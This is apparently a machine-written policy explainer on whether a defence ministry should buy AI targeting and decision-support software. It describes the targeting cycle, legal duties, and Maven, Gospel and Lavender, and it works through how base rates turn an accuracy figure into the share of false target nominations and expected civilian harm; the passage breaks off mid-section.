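# Deciding whether to acquire military AI for targeting and decision support

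## What these systems do and how a strike is decided

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse information and recommend targets or actions to a human, who decides. Armed forces use it for supply, maintenance and staff work as well as for attack. The contested use is targeting, in which the software nominates a person, object or place and an officer approves or refuses the strike. The US military runs one such platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

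A defence ministry offered a targeting system can accept it, reject it, or accept it with conditions. Good conditions are hard to write without knowing how strikes are decided. If a human must approve every strike, for example, how much protection that gives depends on what the software did before the human looked, and on what other checks are made between the first suspicion and the strike.

### What the software consists of

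Most of the products on offer combine image recognition, data fusion and language models.

To build an image recogniser, engineers show a neural network (a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers) many labelled pictures and adjust the numbers until its labels match the ones supplied. The network can then mark likely tanks or launchers in new footage, usually with a score for how well each one fits. It learns patterns in the training pictures, so it can fail on unfamiliar scenery. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

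Data fusion joins records from many sources that seem to concern the same thing. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation as using one set of models to track vehicles and structures in images and another to search text for hostile actors and places. The platform alerts operators when conditions they have defined occur. A photograph of a truck proves little on its own, but it is much better evidence when combined with a missile unit's radio signal from the same spot. This holds only if the sources are independent, since two feeds that repeat the same old report can be mistaken for two pieces of evidence. Fusion software can also compare a person's calls, contacts and movements with those of known suspects and score the resemblance. Israel's Lavender reportedly ranks individuals in roughly this way, while its companion, Gospel, proposes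 buildings.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, summarise reports, answer questions in plain English and draft options. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), a US defence official described how staff might give such a model a list of possible targets, ask which to strike first, and then vet the answer. INSS's *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine* (2026) cites American press reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, target identification and simulations during strikes on Iran. Probasco and colleagues see nothing wrong in principle with using language models in this role, but they worry about how broadly the models will be used. Vendors have demonstrated a single chat window that identifies enemy units, looks up facts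 about a country, proposes a plan and sends commands to a drone, and users will probably try such a flexible tool on tasks that nobody has tested.

The same paper divides decision support by purpose into awareness of what is there, planning and execution, and prediction. An officer can often check a claim about what is there against another sensor within the same hour, but prediction deserves more suspicion. Even weather forecasting, which has dense measurements and well-understood physics behind it, is reliable only about a week ahead, and predictions of an enemy's next move have neither. Few tactical or operational models based on anything other than physics have ever been adequately validated.

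### The targeting cycle

Armed forces decide on strikes through a targeting cycle that starts with the commander's aims. The force then finds, checks and approves targets, strikes them and assesses the result. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2021), and the US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018) both divide the cycle into six phases, which overlap in practice.

**Aims.** Within political limits, the commander sets objectives, such as stopping rocket fire on a port, and states which kinds of target serve them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) call the use of AI at this level more an aspiration than a reality, though AI wargames may influence aims indirectly.

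**Target development.** Analysts start with an enemy capability, such as its rocket force, and work down to its parts (stores, launchers, crews) and then to single objects. Each object gets an electronic folder. NATO requires a basic entry to include at least the object's identification, location, function, significance and description. AI is used most heavily at this stage. Image recognition spots trucks, data fusion links them to a unit, and a ranking model moves a warehouse up or down the list of nominated targets.

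**Vetting** is a check by intelligence staff, before a target is approved, that the information behind its nomination is accurate and current. For example, rockets stored in a building may have been moved out and a food distributor may have moved in. The 2018 US doctrine calls vetting "an optional process", which the commander starts for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or may also have a civilian use. Its reasoning is that vetting every target would strain the intelligence agencies and take attention away from the risky cases. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. In NATO's version, intelligence staff run a quality control on the underlying information, which then informs the decision on whether the target is valid.

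Selective vetting makes sense when people produce nominations slowly and know which ones worry them. It seems weaker when software multiplies the nominations, because the agencies' capacity to vet them stays the same and someone has to guess, or use a model to predict, which ones are risky. A 2016 Pentagon manual, disclosed in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016), warns that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions".

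**Legal and collateral-damage assessment.** In NATO's procedure, a board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, led by the commander or a delegate, confirms that attacking the target would serve military aims and be lawful. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Specialists then match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. Computers have done much of this arithmetic for years. The Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) reports in *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* that the established US tools and data supported more than 500 strike packages in fiscal 2025. Newer AI tools could add maps of critical infrastructure to the damage estimate, and one American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. Where civilians may die, US doctrine bars commanders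 from deciding by a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone.

At the approval stage, the commander accepts, amends or rejects a prioritised list of targets. The draft list often has more targets than the available forces can attack, so staff draw a cut line across it. A model that ranks targets therefore affects which ones get hit, even if a human reads and signs for every target above the line.

**Strike.** Crews plan the mission, confirm the target's identity, and call off the attack if they find that the target is not a military objective or that the expected civilian harm is excessive. AI can help track a moving target or alert operators when a phone reaches a given address.

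After a strike, analysts assess the damage, record civilian casualties and recommend whether to strike again. AI can speed up the comparison of images taken before and after.

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which staff have days or weeks to prepare. For a launcher that appears on a road this afternoon, they use dynamic targeting and complete the same steps within roughly the current 24 hours. US doctrine keeps the same general standard of diligence but accepts that staff may know the target in less detail. AI's speed is most useful in these cases, when the target folder holds the least information.

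### The three legal duties

An object is not lawful to attack just because it is on a target list, as NATO's doctrine stresses. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, puts three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks.

*Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) or civilian objects. If the warehouse holds only flour, nobody may strike it. When there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, NATO's rule is to presume that it is not.

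*Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A few rockets in the cellar of a full apartment block are a military objective, but destroying the block to reach them would very likely be unlawful.

*Precautions* means doing everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians through the choice of weapon, method and timing. For example, if workers in the building next door go home at six, the force waits until seven to strike.

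Software can supply facts for all three, such as what the building is, who lives nearby and when they leave. It can't measure whether the expected deaths are "excessive", because that means weighing them against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. NATO leaves that judgement to the commander, advised by a lawyer.

### What is new, and what "disruptive" means

Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. Wood and colleagues note that the early ones relied on complex decision trees, which specialists expanded by hand as they added knowledge. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of calculating an aircraft's range. The program applies a formula to fuel and speed, the same input always gives the same answer, and an officer who doubts the answer can redo the calculation.

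Machine learning replaces the handwritten rules with patterns that the program extracts from examples. This lets it process material for which nobody could have written rules, such as thousands of hours of drone footage or a foreign army's radio chatter. But it is often hard to follow how the program reached its answer, so an officer who doubts the answer cannot check it by retracing the steps and must go back to the raw intelligence, if there is time.

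Defence planners call a technology "disruptive" when they expect it to change how forces fight or organise so much that existing doctrine, equipment or skills lose much of their value. A system could be disruptive in this sense, for example by greatly changing how a headquarters works, even if it were wrong fairly often.

By that definition the label seems fair for targeting, mainly because of pace. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that the time from collecting intelligence to bombing could reach six months in the Second World War and Vietnam, and AI has shortened it greatly. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger part in designating targets, according to Bloomberg's reading of internal documents, relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The steps of the cycle are old, but more targets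 can now pass through them in a day, and machines write more of the folder.

### Support, autonomy and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI (some people count landmines), and it operates only in the strike phase, whereas decision support can be used in every phase. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the main difference is how an error leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a human believes the output and acts on it. The safety of decision support therefore depends on whether the human can challenge, correct or ignore the output.

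Three phrases describe the human's role in a strike. With a human *in the loop*, no strike happens until a person acts. With a human *on the loop*, the system goes ahead unless a person stops it. With the human *out of the loop*, the system selects and attacks targets with no supervisor able to intervene. The same system can move between these categories. For example, the American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator orders each engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which category a system belongs to. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points to a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

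A system that requires human approval can also come to work like an autonomous weapon without anyone changing a setting. Suppose an officer sees only the software's summary of each nomination and approves every one within seconds. The officer is formally in the loop but leaves the target list unchanged, so people on the ground face the same risk of being wrongly targeted as they would from an autonomous weapon running the same software. A useful test is whether the officer would reject a nomination if the software were wrong.

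American commanders say that humans, not machines, decide what to strike. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026, in a statement that *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reproduces. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting and AI controlling the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Cooper may well be right about who has the authority, but his statement leaves open how far the software has already narrowed the choice. Although a commander can refuse a target on the software's list, it is hard to notice one that the ranking left out. Cooper also wrote that AI turns work of hours or days into seconds, and the faster the rest of the process runs, the more the human check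 looks like the delay. Critics made this complaint at a Washington hearing in September 2026, as *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, and a buyer needs to find out whether it does.

The Cove, a professional-education site of the Australian Army, compares official wording on human involvement. Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement", NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the US directive on autonomy in weapons for designs that let commanders and operators exercise judgement. None of these phrases specifies how much time a reviewer must have or what evidence the reviewer must see.

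### One word for many functions

Wood and colleagues object to arguing for or against "military AI" as a whole. They cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, an enabling technology with so many uses that a general verdict would mean very little. In their examples, Clearview AI's face recognition, offered to Ukraine, raises questions of bias and false matches. Primer's software, which transcribes and translates intercepted Russian speech, could instead flag a harmless local expression as suspect, so evidence about one system is almost no use in judging the other.

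The objection seems right, and for a buyer it means judging each function separately, whether that is finding vehicles in images, merging reports, summarising them, ranking targets or scoring people. Wood and colleagues observe that an intelligence tool and a nomination tool can make the same mistake, equally inaccurate in both cases, and that one is more serious than the other because of what the output is for. A ministry could reasonably buy a vendor's image search for its analysts, allow the system to nominate radars and launchers as targets after trials, and refuse the module that scores individuals.

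The ministry has to judge the assembled system as well as each function, because functions that pass separate evaluations can still fail when combined. In a fused platform, one function's output becomes another's input, so a wrong label on a photograph can lead to a confidently worded sentence in a summary and then a high place in a ranking.

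## Stating the military gain and the alternatives

Before the vendor's first demonstration, a ministry should write down what it wants the system for, how it will measure the gain, and what else it could do with the money. "Decision advantage" is too vague an aim, because no trial could show that a system had failed to provide it. A usable aim might be to cut the typical time from detecting a mobile launcher to the commander's decision from forty minutes to fifteen, without raising the share of false targets (people or objects wrongly identified as lawful to attack). The baseline would be the same staff using their present software. These figures are illustrative, but a trial could show that a system had missed them, and the ministry would then know not to buy it.

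### Four gains drawn from the same hours

Advocates of targeting software tend to conflate four gains: fewer staff, faster decisions, more targets struck, and better decisions. The first three are fairly easy to measure, but the fourth is much harder because someone has to find out afterwards which nominated targets were real, which real targets the staff missed, and whether the strikes served the commander's aims.

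The gains also compete with one another, because this kind of software mostly saves working hours and a headquarters can use each saved hour only once. In a hypothetical headquarters, twenty analysts each work ten hours a day and handle 100 targets between them, spending 90 minutes building each target's folder and 30 minutes checking it. Software then cuts the building time to 15 minutes.

| What the headquarters does | Analysts | Targets a day | Checking per target | Total work per target |
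|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the software | 20 | 100 | 30 min | 120 min |
| Cuts staff | 8 | 100 | 30 min | 45 min |
| Handles more targets | 20 | about 267 | 30 min | 45 min |
| Checks for longer | 20 | 100 | 105 min | 120 min |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a 60% cut in staff, 2.7 times as many targets, or more than three times as much checking, but no headquarters gets all of these at once. A headquarters that spends all the saved time on checking decides no faster than before. If checkers keep missing the same share of false targets, one that handles 2.7 times as many targets will also approve 2.7 times as many false ones.

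### From drone footage to a permanent programme

The best-known evidence for these gains comes from Maven. In 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, set up a team under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, to bring machine learning into military operations. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a first version that sorted drone footage for possible militant hideouts. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) cites reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that US forces had it in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after protests over the work, and Palantir replaced it. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, officials first publicly tied Maven to individual strikes only in February 2024, after air strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes.

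The staffing claim comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with the corps's members and contractors and on a visit to one of its development exercises. In these exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, soldiers practised the whole process from finding a target to firing at it, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds at practice targets. At least 21 companies took part. Developers worked in 90-day cycles, each timed to an exercise, so soldiers could report faults quickly. For example, soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. The first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting.

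Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history. But the comparison covers output and staffing, not how often either cell was wrong or how many civilians it put at risk. The corps was also firing at practice targets, where a mistake could not kill civilians, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

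Satellites, networks and databases also improved over the nearly twenty years between the two cells, and not all of that improvement came from AI. Probasco explains that without Maven, the Army staff who coordinate fire did not have easy access to satellite data. An ordinary database with the same feeds might have delivered part of the saving, so a ministry should compare an AI system with good conventional software as well as with its current practice.

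Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the work at the corps, has since given a much smaller ratio. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing The Economist, he said the system let a tenth as many people plan a campaign as large as the Iraq War. Planning a war and running a targeting cell are different jobs, so both ratios could be right. A ministry should work out which job its headquarters does before it promises savings.

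Evidence on speed is thinner. Wikipedia's *Project Maven* cites one senior targeting officer's estimate of 80 target decisions an hour with the software, compared with 30 without it, or 45 seconds each instead of two minutes. Army leaders hope for 1,000 an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as chosen. At that rate, each person in a 20-person cell would have 72 seconds per decision if they all worked alone and did nothing else.

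Use of Maven has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five commands. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record (a permanent programme with stable funding) by the end of September. People rarely keep using software that doesn't help them, so the growth is some evidence that Maven is useful, but the evidence is weaker because senior leadership ordered its adoption.

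### The strikes on Iran

The US air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Klare writes that Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and drafted an attack plan, including munitions. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems to do this.

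The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. Stanley told a conference in September that Maven had helped to strike 13,000 targets in that time. It is unclear how many of those strikes depended on the software. A Reuters report, carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), counted "thousands" of US strikes over three weeks, with or without Maven's help. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined in April to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

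*The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) describes a court statement in which Stanley made a more specific claim. He credited Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI that runs inside Maven, with helping to deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in four days. He did not explain how operators had used Grok. The government filed the statement to seek the dismissal of a lawsuit that could shut down a power plant supplying xAI's data centres, so it had a strong reason to make Grok sound essential.

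The strike rate also needs careful interpretation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, whereas the White House figure averages about 340 a day over the 38 days. Analysts had probably prepared many of the first day's target folders in peacetime, for sites that do not move. If so, the first-day figure partly reflects years of ordinary staff work.

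It is also unclear what the strikes achieved. By July, Admiral Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

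It would be unfair to blame targeting software for a war plan. US officials also reasonably argue that hitting Iranian forces again quickly stops them from rebuilding. But a count of targets struck does not measure that effect. A ministry that expects this gain should name the effect in its statement of aims, such as fewer enemy missile launches each week, and track it.

### Uses beyond targeting

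Some of the clearest savings may come from uses other than targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examine two such uses that nobody has yet fully built.

The first is ammunition supply for artillery. If Maven helps guns fire faster, they run out of ammunition sooner. Planners now collect stock reports from each unit, which are reputedly incomplete and inaccurate, then check by phone, email or chat what is available and how to move it. Maven already holds the list of planned targets and could use it to forecast demand. If it also had data on stock levels, transport and road conditions, it could keep a draft order and delivery plan up to date for a commander to approve.

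CSET's other case is the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process by which a US headquarters turns guidance into a day's flights. Planners choose targets, match them to weapons and aircraft, add tankers and escorts, and write the orders. Adding a target late is hard because it disrupts other parts of the plan, such as refuelling times. Allocating aircraft takes 12 to 18 hours, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could cut to perhaps a few, including review. They don't expect it to choose weapons reliably, and would leave that to experienced planners.

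These are forecasts, and those for target selection rest on the experience of the XVIII Airborne Corps, which is limited evidence. They are still plausible, partly because much of the work needs no new kind of AI. Parcel companies solve similar scheduling problems every day with established algorithms. The main obstacle, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, is that the necessary data is kept in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. A ministry would have to fix this whichever software it bought, and doing so might deliver a good part of the gain.

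Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put data specialists beside its operators during the Iran war, and they built about 33 small applications in two weeks. One gives the commander a summary of the past day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours. The figures come from the command's own data chief, but they are easy to believe. A mistake in the summary usually does little harm. For example, if it wrongly lists a cargo flight as having arrived on time, the people waiting for the cargo will notice.

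Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Ukraine's Delta system, which combines intelligence from many sources, with Israel's Gospel and Lavender as software that mostly supports targeting. They cite all three as evidence of adoption. An army fighting off an invasion has little time for software that doesn't help, so its adoption of a system is a fairly good sign that the system is useful. But adoption is weak evidence of how large the gain is, or of whether it comes from the AI or from letting units share a map.

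### The humanitarian case

One argument for buying these systems is that they could spare civilians, since people make deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention two other mistakes, NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

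Software can keep watching a street at four in the morning, when an analyst's attention has faded, and it can search far more footage for signs of civilian life than a human staff could. A single shared record also keeps planners from working from old copies of a target list, which may still show a building as a target after colleagues have moved it to the no-strike list. If staff spend less time putting together target folders, they also have more time to check them.

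All of this is possible, but a buyer has to ask for it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

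Software built to recognise military vehicles makes vehicles easier to find, but it may not protect the civilians inside them. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The detection was correct and gave the commander another target, but no better idea of who was in it. By Shabibi's account, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

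The humanitarian argument depends heavily on whether militaries use the time saved for checking or for more strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises rough before-and-after figures that Airwars compiled for Somalia. In the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

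If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The figures can't show that Maven caused either increase, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before, and the number of strikes that used AI is secret. But they are evidence against assuming that better software will reduce civilian deaths whatever else changes, since any extra care that Maven made possible was not enough to offset looser rules and more strikes.

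Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept that staff in their ammunition case could use the saved time either to respond faster or to review plans for longer. They also list pressure to cut people and time further among the risks, and conclude that the net effect on civilians will depend largely on the quality of implementation and human oversight. Without a rule, commanders will probably use the time for more strikes, because they can report the number of targets hit but nobody can identify the mistaken strikes that extra checking prevented. A ministry that buys on humanitarian grounds should therefore set a minimum checking time per target and record whether staff keep to it.

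### Four options

For targeting, the choice comes down to four options, which differ in what the software may do and in who gets the saved time.

Option A is to buy no AI for targeting. The ministry can instead spend the money on more analysts, on connecting its databases or on ordinary scheduling software, and it can still buy AI for supply and transport. Option A is not automatically the safe choice, because it leaves all the current human errors in place.

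Under option B, the software only checks target records. People nominate every target, and the software looks for reasons to doubt them, such as when the newest image is six years old or the coordinates fall inside a site on the no-strike list. It might catch the kind of outdated record that reportedly led to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. If it misses a problem, the force is mostly no worse off than before, unless staff check less carefully because they assume the software has already done it. B offers better decisions but very little of the other three gains, and it could even slow targeting if it raises many false alarms.

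Option C lets the software nominate targets but caps the number that a headquarters may process in a given time. The ministry can base the cap on how many targets its reviewers can check. Ten reviewers working ten hours a day, with at least 30 minutes for each target, can handle up to 200 a day. The force can still search more widely and prepare target folders faster. Commanders will most want to lift the cap in a crisis, when tired reviewers most need it. A separate allowance for moving targets that threaten the force's own troops would relieve some of that pressure. The cap also does not stop a reviewer from accepting the software's nomination uncritically, even with half an hour to check it.

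With option D, the software nominates targets, and only the supply of weapons, aircraft and approving officers limits the tempo. The US Army hopes to make 1,000 decisions an hour, which would bring it closer to this option. D makes most sense for a country under missile attack, where every launcher that escapes will fire again. It is much less useful in a long campaign against fixed sites, where the force may just run out of targets sooner.

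To justify choosing D over C, a ministry needs evidence about the strikes that D adds, because judging D by its average strike would overstate its benefit. A headquarters that ranks its targets well hits the most important ones first under either option, so the strikes D adds are against less important targets, probably with weaker intelligence behind them.

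## Estimating how often the system will be wrong

Vendors tend to summarize a targeting system's performance with one accuracy figure, such as 95%. A ministry deciding whether to let software nominate targets needs to know what share of the nominations will be false. It can't work that out from the accuracy figure without the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines. The base rate is usually low, because streets and fields contain far more cars, sheds and civilians than launchers and fighters.

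### How 95% accuracy can leave half the nominations false

A hypothetical system examines 10,000 objects, of which 500 are real targets. It flags 90% of the real targets (450) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,500 objects (475). Just over half of the 925 objects it flags are therefore not targets.

The system has still classified 9,475 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so the vendor can truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 95%. A program that never flagged anything would also score 95%, because it would be right about all 9,500 harmless objects.

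Finding more of the real targets barely reduces the share of false nominations. If the system found all 500, about 49% of its nominations would still be false. Flagging fewer harmless objects helps much more. If the system wrongly flags 1% of them instead of 5%, false nominations fall from 475 to 95, or about 17% of the total. The table shows variations of the example, all assuming that the system finds 90% of real targets.

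| Objects examined | Real targets | Harmless objects wrongly flagged | Real targets found | False nominations | Share of nominations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 5% | 450 | 25 | 5% |

The bottom row could represent a vendor's demonstration, in which half the pictures show a target. The software is the same as in the top row, but only one nomination in twenty is false. The rows with 100 real targets could represent the same front a few months into a campaign, after the force has destroyed most of the targets. If the software keeps examining as many objects as before, a much larger share of its nominations will be false, even though nobody has changed it.

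For other cases, let b be the base rate, d the share of real targets that the system detects, and f the share of harmless objects that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of nominations that are false = f × (1 − b) ÷ [f × (1 − b) + d × b]

Most of these systems give each object a score, and someone sets the cut-off above which an object is nominated as a target. Lowering the cut-off raises both d and f, so the force finds more real targets but also nominates more harmless objects. A single accuracy figure applies to one cut-off and one base rate, and both may be different when the buyer uses the system.

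### From false nominations to expected harm

A false nomination harms nobody if a reviewer rejects it. A rough estimate of the harm from false targets therefore needs four numbers:

expected harm = nominations × share false × share not caught × harm per strike

Suppose that reviewers and later checks miss one in five of the 475 false nominations in the example, and that each resulting strike kills three civilians. The force would then carry out 95 strikes on false targets and kill 285 civilians. With the lower rate of wrong flags, it would kill 57.

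The four numbers affect one another. If nominations double and the number of reviewers stays the same, each check gets shorter and the share of errors not caught will probably rise. If that share rises from 20% to 30% while nominations double, expected harm triples. This share is also the hardest of the four to estimate in advance, partly because people may accept a machine's advice when they could have known better (automation bias).

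The formula leaves out civilians who die near real targets, so a ministry has to estimate those deaths separately. It also leaves out harm done by real targets that the system misses, such as a launcher that keeps firing. The ministry should also do the same calculation for its current staff.

### The accuracy figures for Maven

The best-known public accuracy figures for a system in service are now old. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Bloomberg report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), opens with a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned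 tank and soldiers confirmed the choice before a message went to a rocket launcher.

CSIS, a Washington research institute, judges in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the platform's performance has "improved dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. The paper gives no new accuracy figure, and none appears to be public. It would be a mistake to assume either that Maven is still wrong 40% of the time or that the Pentagon's greater use of it implies a particular lower rate.

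Even a current figure of this kind would not fit into the formula, because a rate of "correct identification" may not separate two kinds of mistake. The 40% that the software got wrong might be tanks it overlooked, which endangers the force's own soldiers, or tractors it labelled as tanks, which endangers farmers. Human analysts also got about one object in six wrong.

### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

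The war in Gaza has produced the most detailed public account of AI nominating targets on a large scale. Much of it comes from anonymous soldiers, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute important parts of it.

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli air force soon ran short of prepared targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, but the army did not have that many approved targets.

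*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), software that helps the Israeli army find targets. Its hundreds of predictive algorithms search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks, and produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits, and did a week's work in 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had found about 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the machine produced 100 a day. By 10 November 2023, according to Ben Daniel, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets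 in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

Lavender scores people from 1 to 100, according to Fortune (2024). Dwoskin lists factors that could raise a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, or appearing in Hamas files. Citing six Israeli intelligence officers, Abraham (2024) reported that the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A companion program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people Lavender had marked so the army could bomb them after they entered their family homes, usually at night.

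Abraham's sources said Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army had reportedly checked a sample of Lavender's output, found it 90% accurate, and then approved the system for widespread use. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, notes that an error rate of 10% could mean thousands of misidentified civilians, and 10% of 37,000 is 3,700 people.

This 10% is the share of nominations that were wrong, which is the kind of number a buyer should ask for. A vendor could have made the same performance look far better by quoting the share of non-militants who were wrongly named. If Lavender had scored all of Gaza's roughly two million people, 3,700 false names would be about 0.2% of those who were not militants.

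The 10% figure is uncertain because whoever checked the sample had to decide what makes someone a militant, and Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group. Gaza may also be an unusually favourable place for such software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* describes one of the densest intelligence networks in any modern conflict zone, with almost constant aerial surveillance. A buyer with less data about a less familiar population would probably get a higher share of false names.

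### The dispute over 20-second checks

One officer told Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person Lavender had marked was male. Fortune said it could not verify the anonymous accounts.

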